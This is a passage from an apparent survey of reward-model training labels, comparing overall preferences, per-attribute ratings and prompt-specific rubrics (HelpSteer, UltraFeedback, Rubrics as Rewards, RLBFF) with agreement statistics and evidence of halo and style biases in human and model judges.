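NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model did much less well on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and for bias towards length and formatting. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measured its accuracy at 69.5%, just behind an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference pairs. A reward model trained on part of HelpSteer3-Preference later reached 82.4%. The 69.5% is an average that includes cases where style favours the correct answer, so it doesn't isolate length bias, but it gives little support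 to the idea that five outputs solve that problem.

Even a good score on a newer benchmark isn't enough to decide which labels to use. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy is necessary for successful reinforcement learning but not sufficient, because the result also depends on how the reward model fits the rest of the training. The assistants in the table are from the generation of Llama 3 and early GPT-4, and later models are far more capable.

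Later work uses SteerLM mainly for comparison. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that a modified version of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and produced text with very high perplexity. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses a model fine-tuned on a SteerLM-style list of attributes and levels as one of the baselines for a newer way of controlling language models.

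### UltraFeedback: attribute ratings from GPT-4

Having people rate each answer three times on five attributes is expensive, and a language model can do it much more cheaply. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty (expressing the right amount of uncertainty) and helpfulness, using written descriptions of each level. It saw all four answers at once and had to give a reason for each score.

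The researchers trained a reward model on the average of the four ratings. Across four datasets, it agreed with human choices 71.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.9% for a version trained on GPT-4's overall scores. About three quarters of the difference came from one dataset. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage could come from GPT-4 seeing the answers side by side instead of from rating separate aspects, because it gave the overall scores one answer at a time.

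When three students compared 400 pairs of answers, GPT-4 agreed with them 59.7% of the time on average, and they agreed with one another about 56% of the time. This supports GPT-4's overall comparisons, but the students didn't rate the four aspects, so it provides little evidence about whether GPT-4's ratings distinguish honesty from truthfulness. Wang, Zeng and colleagues object that a dataset like this can only be as accurate as GPT-4, which tends to prefer its own answers. OpenAI's terms also restrict commercial use of such data.

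Developers often turn these ratings into one chosen and one rejected answer, the format that DPO needs. Suppose GPT-4 gave four answers these scores:

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.75 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |

If the developer keeps A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one, the pair no longer shows that B's problem was truthfulness, or that B was more helpful than A. A pair of A and D would look the same, although the gap is more than three times as large. B and C have the same average, so they form no pair, even though one is more truthful and the other more helpful. A developer who later decides to put truthfulness first can re-rank the answers using the original ratings, but not using the pairs.

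The pairs also don't show whether the chosen answer was good. *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (2025) applies absolute cut-offs to UltraFeedback's ratings. One test, for example, counts an answer as correct only if its instruction-following and helpfulness scores are both at least 4. Answer B passes that test but fails a second one, which requires a 5 for both honesty and truthfulness. We couldn't work out either result from knowing only that B lost to A.

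NVIDIA lost information in the same way when it made pairs for DPO. It discarded every prompt whose two answers had equal helpfulness scores, even if the answers differed in correctness or length. This left 7,221 of about 10,150 pairs. Newer projects still build on GPT-4's rating scheme. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which answers are worth judging, takes its rating prompts from UltraFeedback.

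## The case for criteria written for each prompt

HelpSteer's five attributes and UltraFeedback's four aspects stay the same whatever the user asks. A good answer should warn against bleach when the question is about the wool jumper and mention concussion when it is about a headache after a fall, but a list meant for every prompt can't include such details. If an answer leaves them out, a rater can record the omission only indirectly, by taking a point or two off correctness.

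Some developers therefore use a new list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric or checklist, and have a language model mark each answer against it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the list has to be specific to the question. A reward that judged every answer on whether it was correct, complete, concise and useful did worse than rewards based on a separate list for each question. They think the generic criteria did not cover what particular questions required or the usual mistakes in answering them.

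Rubrics are mainly useful for questions that a program can't mark. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, also describes their use in mathematics, where they can penalise faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

### From a question to a reward

Gunjal's team at the data company Scale AI used OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3-mini to write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, with a reference answer to each question as a guide. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a common mistake).

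One question is about a 65-kilogram man whose blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he get in the first four hours? According to the reference answer, the usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but doctors should start with about 150 because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Four of the seven criteria are:

| Criterion | Label | Original weight | Weight in training |
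|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 5 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | Essential | 5 | 1.0 |
| Explains that a partial correction avoids complications | Important | 4 | 0.7 |
| Does not mention the risks of correcting too quickly | Pitfall | −1 | 0.9, with the wording reversed |

The last criterion is a penalty, so an answer that leaves out the risks loses a point. For training, the researchers gave all criteria with the same label the same weight. They also reworded the pitfall criteria so that an answer earns credit for avoiding the mistake.

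A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or not met (c = 0), and the reward is

reward = Σ_j w_j · c_j / Σ_j w_j

Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with longer and shorter lists.

Suppose one answer applies the formula and recommends 150 mEq, but explains nothing. On these four criteria it gets 2.0 out of 3.6, or 0.56. Another answer applies the formula and explains the danger of correcting too quickly, but recommends 400 mEq. It gets 2.6 out of 3.6, or 0.72, despite the wrong dose. With the original weights, the two answers would tie at 9 points. Under the instructions for writing rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid. In a weighted sum, however, other criteria can make up for the missing one, which makes reward hacking possible.

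In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) build preference pairs by scoring answers about images against criteria. Their judge gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 in three separate runs, and they keep the median. As a safeguard, the chosen answer in each pair must get full marks on its essential criteria, except that one may get a half mark. Training on these pairs raised a model's average score on three tests from 81.1 to 82.7, while training on pairs selected by outcome alone lowered it to 75.8.

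### One mark per criterion, or one score for the whole list

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list of criteria, with its labels, and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. The judge weighs the criteria itself, much as a rater does when giving an overall preference. The developer no longer has to choose numerical weights, but can't see how much each criterion contributed.

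A judge can also read the whole list of criteria at once and return a separate mark for each. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares this with sending each criterion as its own request. Separate requests are usually meant to avoid the halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of an answer influences the marks for particular qualities.

In Gunjal's experiments, a single score for the whole list worked best overall. The team used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The test was HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. The following results are for 1,000 prompts held out of training:

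| What the judge used to score an answer from 1 to 10 | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| The same, plus a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Using a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points when neither the rubric's writer nor the judge had a reference answer, and by 4.2 points when a reference was available. The 8.1-point gain doesn't depend on a stronger model writing the rubric. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics without references and also judged the answers, the score was 32.7%.

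HealthBench probably favours this method, because it also marks answers against rubrics and the training prompts came from the same collection. In the team's main experiments, the method improved on plain scores from 1 to 10 by as much as 31% on HealthBench, but by only 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative increases, not percentage points.

The importance labels and pitfall penalties mattered less than the range of criteria. In a separate comparison, the full rubrics gave a score of 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls left the score unchanged, removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The researchers suggest that the pitfalls did not help because it is hard for models to predict which mistakes other models will make.

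### Checklists drawn from failed answers

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) base each prompt's checklist on possible mistakes. Four small models of different sizes answer the prompt, and a model with 72 billion parameters uses their answers to list the ways an answer could fail. It then turns these into yes-or-no questions and gives each one a weight from 0 to 100. The team made checklists for 130,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots.

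In early experiments, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore added one fixed criterion, with full weight, to the checklist written for each prompt. It required the answer to address the request directly, stay on topic and suit the context.

The 72-billion-parameter model also acts as the judge. For each criterion, the researchers average 25 of its scores, each from 0 to 100. If code can check a requirement, such as using a particular word, the model also writes a program, whose result counts as much as the judge's average. A weighted average across the criteria gives each answer a total score, and the higher-scoring of two answers becomes the chosen one in a DPO pair. The team keeps the 40% of pairs whose answers differ most on at least one criterion. As with UltraFeedback, the pairs don't preserve the separate scores.

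The closest baseline uses the same judge and almost the same instructions, also with 25 scores, but no checklist. Another baseline uses Skywork, a leading reward model trained on preferences. All the methods trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| How the pairs were chosen | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
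| Same judge, overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist beat the overall score from the same judge by 3 to 8 points on every test. One example, a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, suggests why. One answer was correct and the other was a jumble of several languages. The judge gave both an overall score of 100, but with the checklist it gave the jumbled answer 0.

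The paper's title is too broad, however. The checklist beat Skywork on the first three tests, which measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, but not on the two tests of general assistance. Checklist scores identified the safer of two answers 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for Skywork. A checklist drawn from a harmful request probably consists mostly of what the user asked for. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training.

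### Does one verdict blur the evidence?

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, argue against asking for one verdict on many criteria. Their argument also applies to overall preferences. Suppose a judge compares two answers, and Δ_m is how much better the first one is on criterion m. If the judge considers only that criterion, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(first preferred) = σ( β · Δ_m )

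where β measures how sensitive the judge is to differences. If the judge considers every criterion at once, the probability becomes

P(first preferred) = σ( β · (α_m · Δ_m + Z_m) )

Here α_m is criterion m's share of the total weight, and Z_m is the weighted sum of the differences on all other criteria.

Suppose four criteria have equal weight, β is 1, and the first answer is 2 points better on the recommended dose. A judge who looks only at the dose prefers the first answer 88% of the time. A judge who considers all four criteria prefers it 62% of the time if the answers are otherwise equal, and 44% of the time if the second answer is 1 point better on each of the other criteria. The other criteria can "reinforce, cancel, or reverse" a preference based on one criterion, and we can't tell from the verdict which has happened.

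The researchers measure the loss with Fisher information, which describes how precisely an observation lets us estimate a quantity. The information about Δ_m in one overall verdict, divided by the information in one verdict on m alone, is

α_m² · [ p_all · (1 − p_all) ] / [ p_m · (1 − p_m) ]

where p_all and p_m are the two probabilities above. When both are close to 50%, the ratio is about α_m². With K equally weighted criteria that is 1/K², or 1/16 for four criteria.

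This calculation assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, that they are equally sensitive in both settings, and that an overall judge averages the criteria with weights that add up to 1. If the judge added the differences instead, so that each α was 1, the factor of 1/K² would disappear, though other criteria could still reverse the verdict. The calculation also treats Z_m as fixed, which favors the overall verdict because nobody knows the value of Z_m in practice.

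It also compares one overall verdict with one verdict on a single criterion, but judging K criteria separately takes K verdicts. With the same number of verdicts, the overall judge's disadvantage on each criterion shrinks to 1/K. If the developer needs only the weighted total and the comparisons are close, the two approaches are equally informative under these assumptions. The argument for separate questions is therefore strongest when the developer wants to know about each criterion or change its weight.

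Rubric Curriculum RL changes the weights. A frozen copy of the original model compares each answer with the others in its group, one criterion at a time, and the answer's reward for each criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. For fiction, training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. When the team trained on a single criterion, overall story quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

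The main tests used Qwen3-4B, with GPT-5.2 judging the stories:

| Reward | Fiction: wins against the original model | HealthBench: improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | not reported |
| Criteria added gradually, scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added gradually, comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |
| Rubrics for each prompt | not reported | 13.5% |

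Three professional annotators also preferred the full method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of asking about one criterion at a time, because the full method also changes the criteria over time. In fiction, most of the improvement came from comparing answers instead of scoring them, while on HealthBench most of it came with the gradual introduction of criteria.

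On HealthBench, the full method did slightly better than rubrics written for each prompt, even though it used the same 13 criteria for every conversation. The researchers drew those criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the list suited the test much better than Gunjal's four generic criteria. The two methods also differed in how they used the criteria, so their scores don't show that a fixed list is better. But a well-chosen fixed list may be enough for a narrow field such as health advice.

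### Yes-or-no principles from raters' own comments

So far, models have written most of the lists of criteria. NVIDIA's *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tried to get criteria from human raters' written comments, without asking the raters to fill in a form. The comments covered pairs of answers to about 40,000 prompts, with up to three comments on each answer. A language model extracted principles such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information" from the comments, recorded whether the answer satisfied each one, and quoted the supporting words.

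The team discarded principles with no matching words in the comment and those that an answer only partly satisfied. It then kept a principle only if all the other annotators of that answer had raised something similar. This reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of them against the original comments, and a majority agreed with the extraction for 88.9% of them.

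NVIDIA then trained a reward model to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer satisfies a given principle. The reward is

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

so a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 80% and "No" 20% produces a reward of about 1.39. Like Sparrow's rule reward model, it takes the criterion as input, but it can handle more than a thousand of them.

This model reached 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, while a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences between similar answers reached 78.5% and 68.9%. Part of the lead came from the test procedure, in which the researchers supplied a suitable principle for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%, so choosing the principle accounted for most of the lead on JudgeBench.

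Training Qwen3-32B with a version that reasons before answering raised its score on Arena Hard v2, a harder edition of the test, from 44.0 to 55.6, while training it with the Bradley-Terry model raised the score only to 47.5. However, the Bradley-Terry model scores answers without reasoning, so the principles may not explain the whole gap.

Many of the extracted principles are single words such as "accuracy", which is much less specific than a criterion like "recommends about 150 mEq". The method gives human raters more influence over the criteria but loses some of the detail that makes a prompt-specific rubric useful.

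### Missing and overlapping criteria

A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write rubrics from the prompts alone and then use them to judge pairs of answers. GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with one. When it saw sample answers before writing the rubric, its accuracy rose to 66.8%.

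Overlap is a problem because the reward counts the same quality more than once. In the bicarbonate example, an answer that explains the danger of correcting too quickly can satisfy both the third and fourth criteria, which together make up 44% of the weight in the table. Overlapping criteria also add less evidence than their number suggests. According to the error bound that Shen's team derives, K equally good criteria whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

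K / (1 + (K − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria are worth fewer than two.

To improve a rubric, Shen and colleagues split any criterion that more than two of eight sample answers satisfy, remove near-duplicates, and give correlated criteria less weight. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and accuracy reached 73.3%, compared with 70.0% when the criteria had equal weight. They also discard criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. This removes some faulty criteria, but it could also remove a sound one on which the weaker model does better, such as brevity.

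Models also miss requirements that a prompt only implies. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks even if the user doesn't ask for them. On 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, judges were about 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. Gunjal's team found no such advantage for physicians' rubrics over a model's when the model had a reference answer, which may have supplied the requirements it would otherwise have missed. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) tries to catch such requirements by having a model write criteria from the perspective of several roles.

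### The judge and the author

How well even a good list of criteria works depends on the model that applies it. In Gunjal's tests, the choice of judge mattered less with rubrics. Policies trained with four different judges scored between 25.0% and 27.9% with rubrics, and between 22.0% and 25.4% without them. But several judges can share the same mistake. Rao and Callison-Burch tested language models alongside Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without writing an explanation. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer. If their errors had been independent, about 50% would have matched.

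Some of those supposed errors may reflect unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. Either way, a vote among judges offers limited protection. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives the judge a Python interpreter for criteria that code can check, but code can't check matters of taste. In *CSPF*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that two small open rubric judges predicted human preferences about 54% of the time, compared with 60% for the best existing preference reward model they tested.

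A rubric also moves some of the judgment from the rater to whoever writes it. A doctor comparing two answers about the patient with acidosis could accept a well-argued dose of 100 mEq. If the rubric makes 150 mEq essential, the judge has little reason to accept 100, even if the doctor would have been right to. But other doctors can read the criterion and dispute it, as people could with Sparrow's rules.

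NVIDIA's method lets raters choose what to mention, but only comments that pass its filter count. If one rater objects that the advice is unsafe and the other two write only about its clarity, safety doesn't become a criterion for that answer.

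## Do separate questions give more reliable and more distinct labels?

Sparrow's rules, HelpSteer's attributes and prompt-specific rubrics all depend on different raters giving the same answer similar scores, and on each score containing information the others don't. Either condition can hold without the other. Raters might agree closely on both correctness and helpfulness because the two scores reflect the same impression, so the second score would add little. They might also score a distinct quality, such as politeness, too inconsistently for a reward model to learn from the scores.

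### Agreement on HelpSteer2's five attributes

HelpSteer2 is a useful test because the same annotators scored the same answers on overall helpfulness and on four narrower attributes. Wang and colleagues measured agreement at three stages with quadratic weighted kappa, which weights a 4-point disagreement 16 times as heavily as a 1-point one.

| Attribute | Kappa, first ratings | Kappa, after improvements | Kappa, published data | Mean score (0 to 4) | Standard deviation |
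|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 2.87 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 2.96 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 3.64 | 0.65 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 2.00 | 0.76 |

The improvements included clearer instructions on difficult questions, such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation. The team also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. Finally, it dropped answers on which annotators' helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points, about 10% of the data.

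At every stage, raters agreed about equally well on helpfulness and correctness, and less well on the other three attributes. This looks like the opposite of Sparrow's result, where agreement was higher for specific rules (an alpha of 0.53) than for a general harm rule (0.37).

But narrow questions aren't always concrete. Sparrow's raters judged whether a chatbot had done a particular thing, such as claiming to be human, while HelpSteer2's raters scored answers on graded scales for attributes such as complexity. Two raters can notice the same technical terms in an answer and still give it different complexity scores. In Fine-Grained RLHF, raters mostly agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error but often disagreed about exactly where the error began and ended.

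*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people had given to 29,347 chatbot answers. People who had asked for shorter answers in written comments gave length less weight in their ratings. But raters' stated priorities among broad qualities, such as factuality and creativity, did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

NVIDIA's filtering also favoured helpfulness, because the last step removed answers on which raters disagreed about that attribute. This step raised kappa by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity. Filtering can't explain the whole pattern, because helpfulness already had higher agreement in the first ratings. But together, filtering and other improvements doubled its lead over verbosity from 0.12 to 0.24. Cleaning also greatly raised agreement on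 NVIDIA's later overall preferences between the same answers.

Coherence has a further problem, which is that almost every answer was coherent. When two raters use the scale in much the same way, quadratic weighted kappa is roughly

κ ≈ 1 − (average squared gap between two raters) / (2 × variance of the scores)

The denominator is about 3.2 for helpfulness but only about 0.84 for coherence, so the published kappas imply average squared gaps between raters of about 0.67 for helpfulness and 0.48 for coherence. Single ratings probably varied more than the published scores, which combine several ratings, and allowing for this makes the two gaps about equal. Raters therefore disagreed no more about coherence than about helpfulness, but the answers differed much less in coherence.

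*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise argues that a model judge's reliability coefficient depends partly on which answers the judge scores. Although a low kappa for coherence doesn't show that people are bad at judging it, it's still a useful warning to anyone training on these labels, because a reward model can't learn much from scores that hardly vary.

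### When qualities conflict

A fairer comparison would collect both kinds of label for the same answers and leave them unfiltered. *Safe RLHF* (2023) comes close. It normally had crowdworkers compare answers on helpfulness and safety separately, but for one experiment it collected a single overall preference on answers from the first round of training.

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa if chance agreement is 50% |
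|---|---|---|
| Which answer is more helpful? | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Which answer is safer? | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| Which answer is better overall? | 61.7% | 0.23 |

The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels. They approved at least 90% of those they inspected when the questions were separate, but fewer than 80% when there was only one question.

Raters can disagree about the overall preference even if they judge each quality the same way. Suppose two raters always agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer, but one puts helpfulness first and the other puts safety first. If the more helpful answer is the less safe one in 30% of pairs, they agree on which answer is better overall only 70% of the time. Separate questions keep this disagreement out of the labels, and the developer then has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

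The prompts in that first round came mainly from safety datasets, where such conflicts are common. HelpSteer2's prompts came mostly from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, where a helpful answer is rarely dangerous. This may be why its overall rating was so reliable. The case for separate questions is therefore stronger when the qualities often conflict.

### How much each score adds

Two scores overlap if one predicts the other. The correlation coefficient r measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of one score's variation that a straight-line prediction from the other explains.

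| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, first HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Shared variance, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 | 89% |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 | 25% |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 | 3% |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 | 0.4% |

In HelpSteer2, correctness scores add little information beyond helpfulness scores. Predicting an answer's correctness score from its helpfulness score gives a typical error of about 0.4 points on the five-level scale.

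In HelpSteer2, verbosity scores are almost unrelated to helpfulness scores. Random scores would be too, but the verbosity scores are moderately reliable, with a kappa of 0.548. They are the best argument in HelpSteer2 for asking separate questions, because a developer can use them to discourage long answers without also discouraging helpful ones.

### Halo effect or real connection?

The correlation of 0.943 could be due to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences both scores. A rater who likes the friendly tone of the short answer about the wool jumper might give it a high correctness score without thinking hard about the bleach. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea of the halo effect to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1920 work.

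But correctness may really determine helpfulness. If an answer recommends bleach, following it will ruin the jumper, however friendly the answer is. Wang and colleagues favour this explanation, and suggest that correctness became more important in the second dataset because nearly all the answers were already coherent.

*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) offers some support from maths and logic questions. Li, Ganti and colleagues scored models' explanations on 12 attributes and used the scores to predict which explanation people had preferred. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. Most of the attribute scores came from language models and the preferences from people, so the connection can't come from one rater's overall impression influencing both. However, people and models may be impressed by the same things, and plausibility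 here meant sounding right "regardless of truth".

NVIDIA's definitions also overlap, because helpfulness is an overall rating and correctness includes completeness. An answer that leaves out half of what the user needs should lose points on both scales, even if the rater judges each one independently.

The agreement figures give a rough check on how independent the two scores are. If two raters agree with a kappa of 0.79, the average of three ratings has a reliability of about 0.92. If a rater's mistakes about correctness were unrelated to their mistakes about helpfulness, the two averages could correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if true correctness and true helpfulness were identical. The actual correlation is higher, so a rater who overrates an answer's correctness probably tends to overrate its helpfulness too.

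A halo effect would cause this, but so would ignorance. Someone who doesn't know that bleach damages wool will overrate the short answer on both scales. Some raters may also score everything generously. In each case, the second score is not an independent check on the first.

Scores for different qualities don't always correlate this highly. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) examined existing human ratings for six text-generation tasks and found that most pairs of criteria correlated below 0.5. The highest correlation was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was. None of this identifies the cause of the high correlations in HelpSteer2. That would take an experiment that changes who rates each quality or what the answers being rated contain.

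### Asking about each quality in a separate task

Novikova, Dušek and Rieser tried the first approach in *RankME* (2018). They took 100 short texts from each of three systems that turn structured data into sentences, and had three crowdworkers rate each text for naturalness, informativeness and overall quality. In one version of the experiment, a worker rated all three qualities in a single task, while in the other each quality had its own task.

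The RankME paper also compared three ways of rating texts. The first was an ordinary six-point scale. The second was magnitude estimation, where a worker who thinks a text is twice as good as a reference text gives it twice the score. The third was the paper's own method, RankME, which combines magnitude estimation with ranking the texts against each other.

| Rating method | Agreement on quality, one task | Agreement on quality, separate tasks | Naturalness–quality correlation, one task | Naturalness–quality correlation, separate tasks |
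|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Magnitude estimation | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| RankME | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.28 | −0.04 |

Rating quality and naturalness in separate tasks made the quality ratings much more reliable and removed their correlation with the naturalness ratings. Reliability here means intra-class correlation, a measure of how consistent raters are with each other.

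The first row shows that when workers rated everything together on the six-point scale, they barely agreed with one another about quality (0.02) or naturalness (0.07). Yet the two scores had a correlation of 0.54. If workers couldn't agree about the texts, most of that correlation must have come from the workers themselves, either because their general impression of a text affected both scores or because some workers were stricter than others.

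With RankME, the correlation between informativeness and quality instead rose from 0.55 to 0.74 when workers rated them in separate tasks. Novikova and colleagues attribute the strong correlation to workers seeing the source data in both tasks. Informativeness may also be part of quality, since a text that omits half the facts is a poor text. Correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 could remain correlated in separate tasks for the same reason.

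In the experiment, workers who rated only naturalness did not see the source data, so some of the drop in correlation may come from the missing data rather than the separate tasks. The result is still good evidence that putting several questions on one form, as HelpSteer2 did, can reduce the benefit of asking them.

### What overall scores leave out

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used different people for the two kinds of judgment. One group rated the overall quality of 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and unjustified refusals. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and four language models had written most of them.

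The researchers then used a Lasso regression, a method that sets the weights of weak predictors to zero, to find which errors lowered the overall score. Six of the ten had some effect. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's material had much smaller weights. The four errors with no effect, such as harmful content, each appeared in fewer than 1% of texts, so the experiment can't show whether raters cared about them.

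This connection is much weaker than the correlation of 0.943 in HelpSteer2, but the two sets of labels were collected differently. HelpSteer2's correctness score covers omissions as well as false statements, and the same person gave both scores. Here, different people made the two judgments, and the factual question was only about facts. Noise in the factual labels may also explain part of the gap, since a noisy label predicts anything less well. Agreement on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure, was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals.

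Another test in the same project gave direct evidence of a halo effect. The researchers sometimes showed a text next to a prompt it hadn't been written for, which should lower its score for relevance but not for factual accuracy. The instructions told raters to judge factual errors "regardless of what the request said". Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these mismatched texts, but not more repetition or refusals. They seem to have let a bad impression affect the labels that take the most effort to check.

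Adding specific questions to a form also changes what the overall score measures. The raters who looked for errors gave an overall score too, and in almost every case it correlated more strongly with the errors than the other group's scores did.

### Confident wording hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write in different styles and collected labels for 1,500 texts. They carefully checked 300 of these texts themselves. The figures below are the share of texts marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

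| Style requested | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive and authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Crowdworkers marked errors most often in the cautious texts, where the researchers found the fewest. In assertive texts, crowdworkers marked errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the differences between their error rates for the three styles are uncertain. But chance can't explain how many errors the crowdworkers missed in the first two styles.

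This weakens the case for both kinds of label. The overall scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive a text seemed, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward assertiveness. A reward model trained on the separate factual labels could learn the same thing, and its developer might trust it more because its output is called "factuality".

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested this with answers that they had altered on purpose. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 everyday questions, varying the length and adding factual or language errors, and the researchers corrected the versions by hand where needed. One bad answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Crowdworkers, better-educated annotators and language models then compared the versions. Their choices produced these Elo ratings:

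| Version | Crowdworkers | Expert annotators | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answers with major factual errors above the short correct ones. The 55-point difference means they would choose the wrong answer about 58% of the time. The expert annotators rated the correct answers higher, though they judged only 200 comparisons. GPT-4 also penalised the factual errors, but it penalised bad grammar even more.

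Wu and Aji then asked about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This significantly improved GPT-4's judgments, especially of accuracy, but not the crowdworkers'. A question about accuracy can make a rater give more weight to an error they have noticed, but it doesn't help if the rater never checks the facts.

### Halo effects in model judges

Language models that rate answers can also mix up qualities. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries on several qualities in one reply. GPT-4's scores for coherence and for consistency with the source correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings. A language model writes its scores one after another, so each score becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested model judges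 with 18 kinds of edit, each targeting a particular quality, and also found that the judges confused the criteria.

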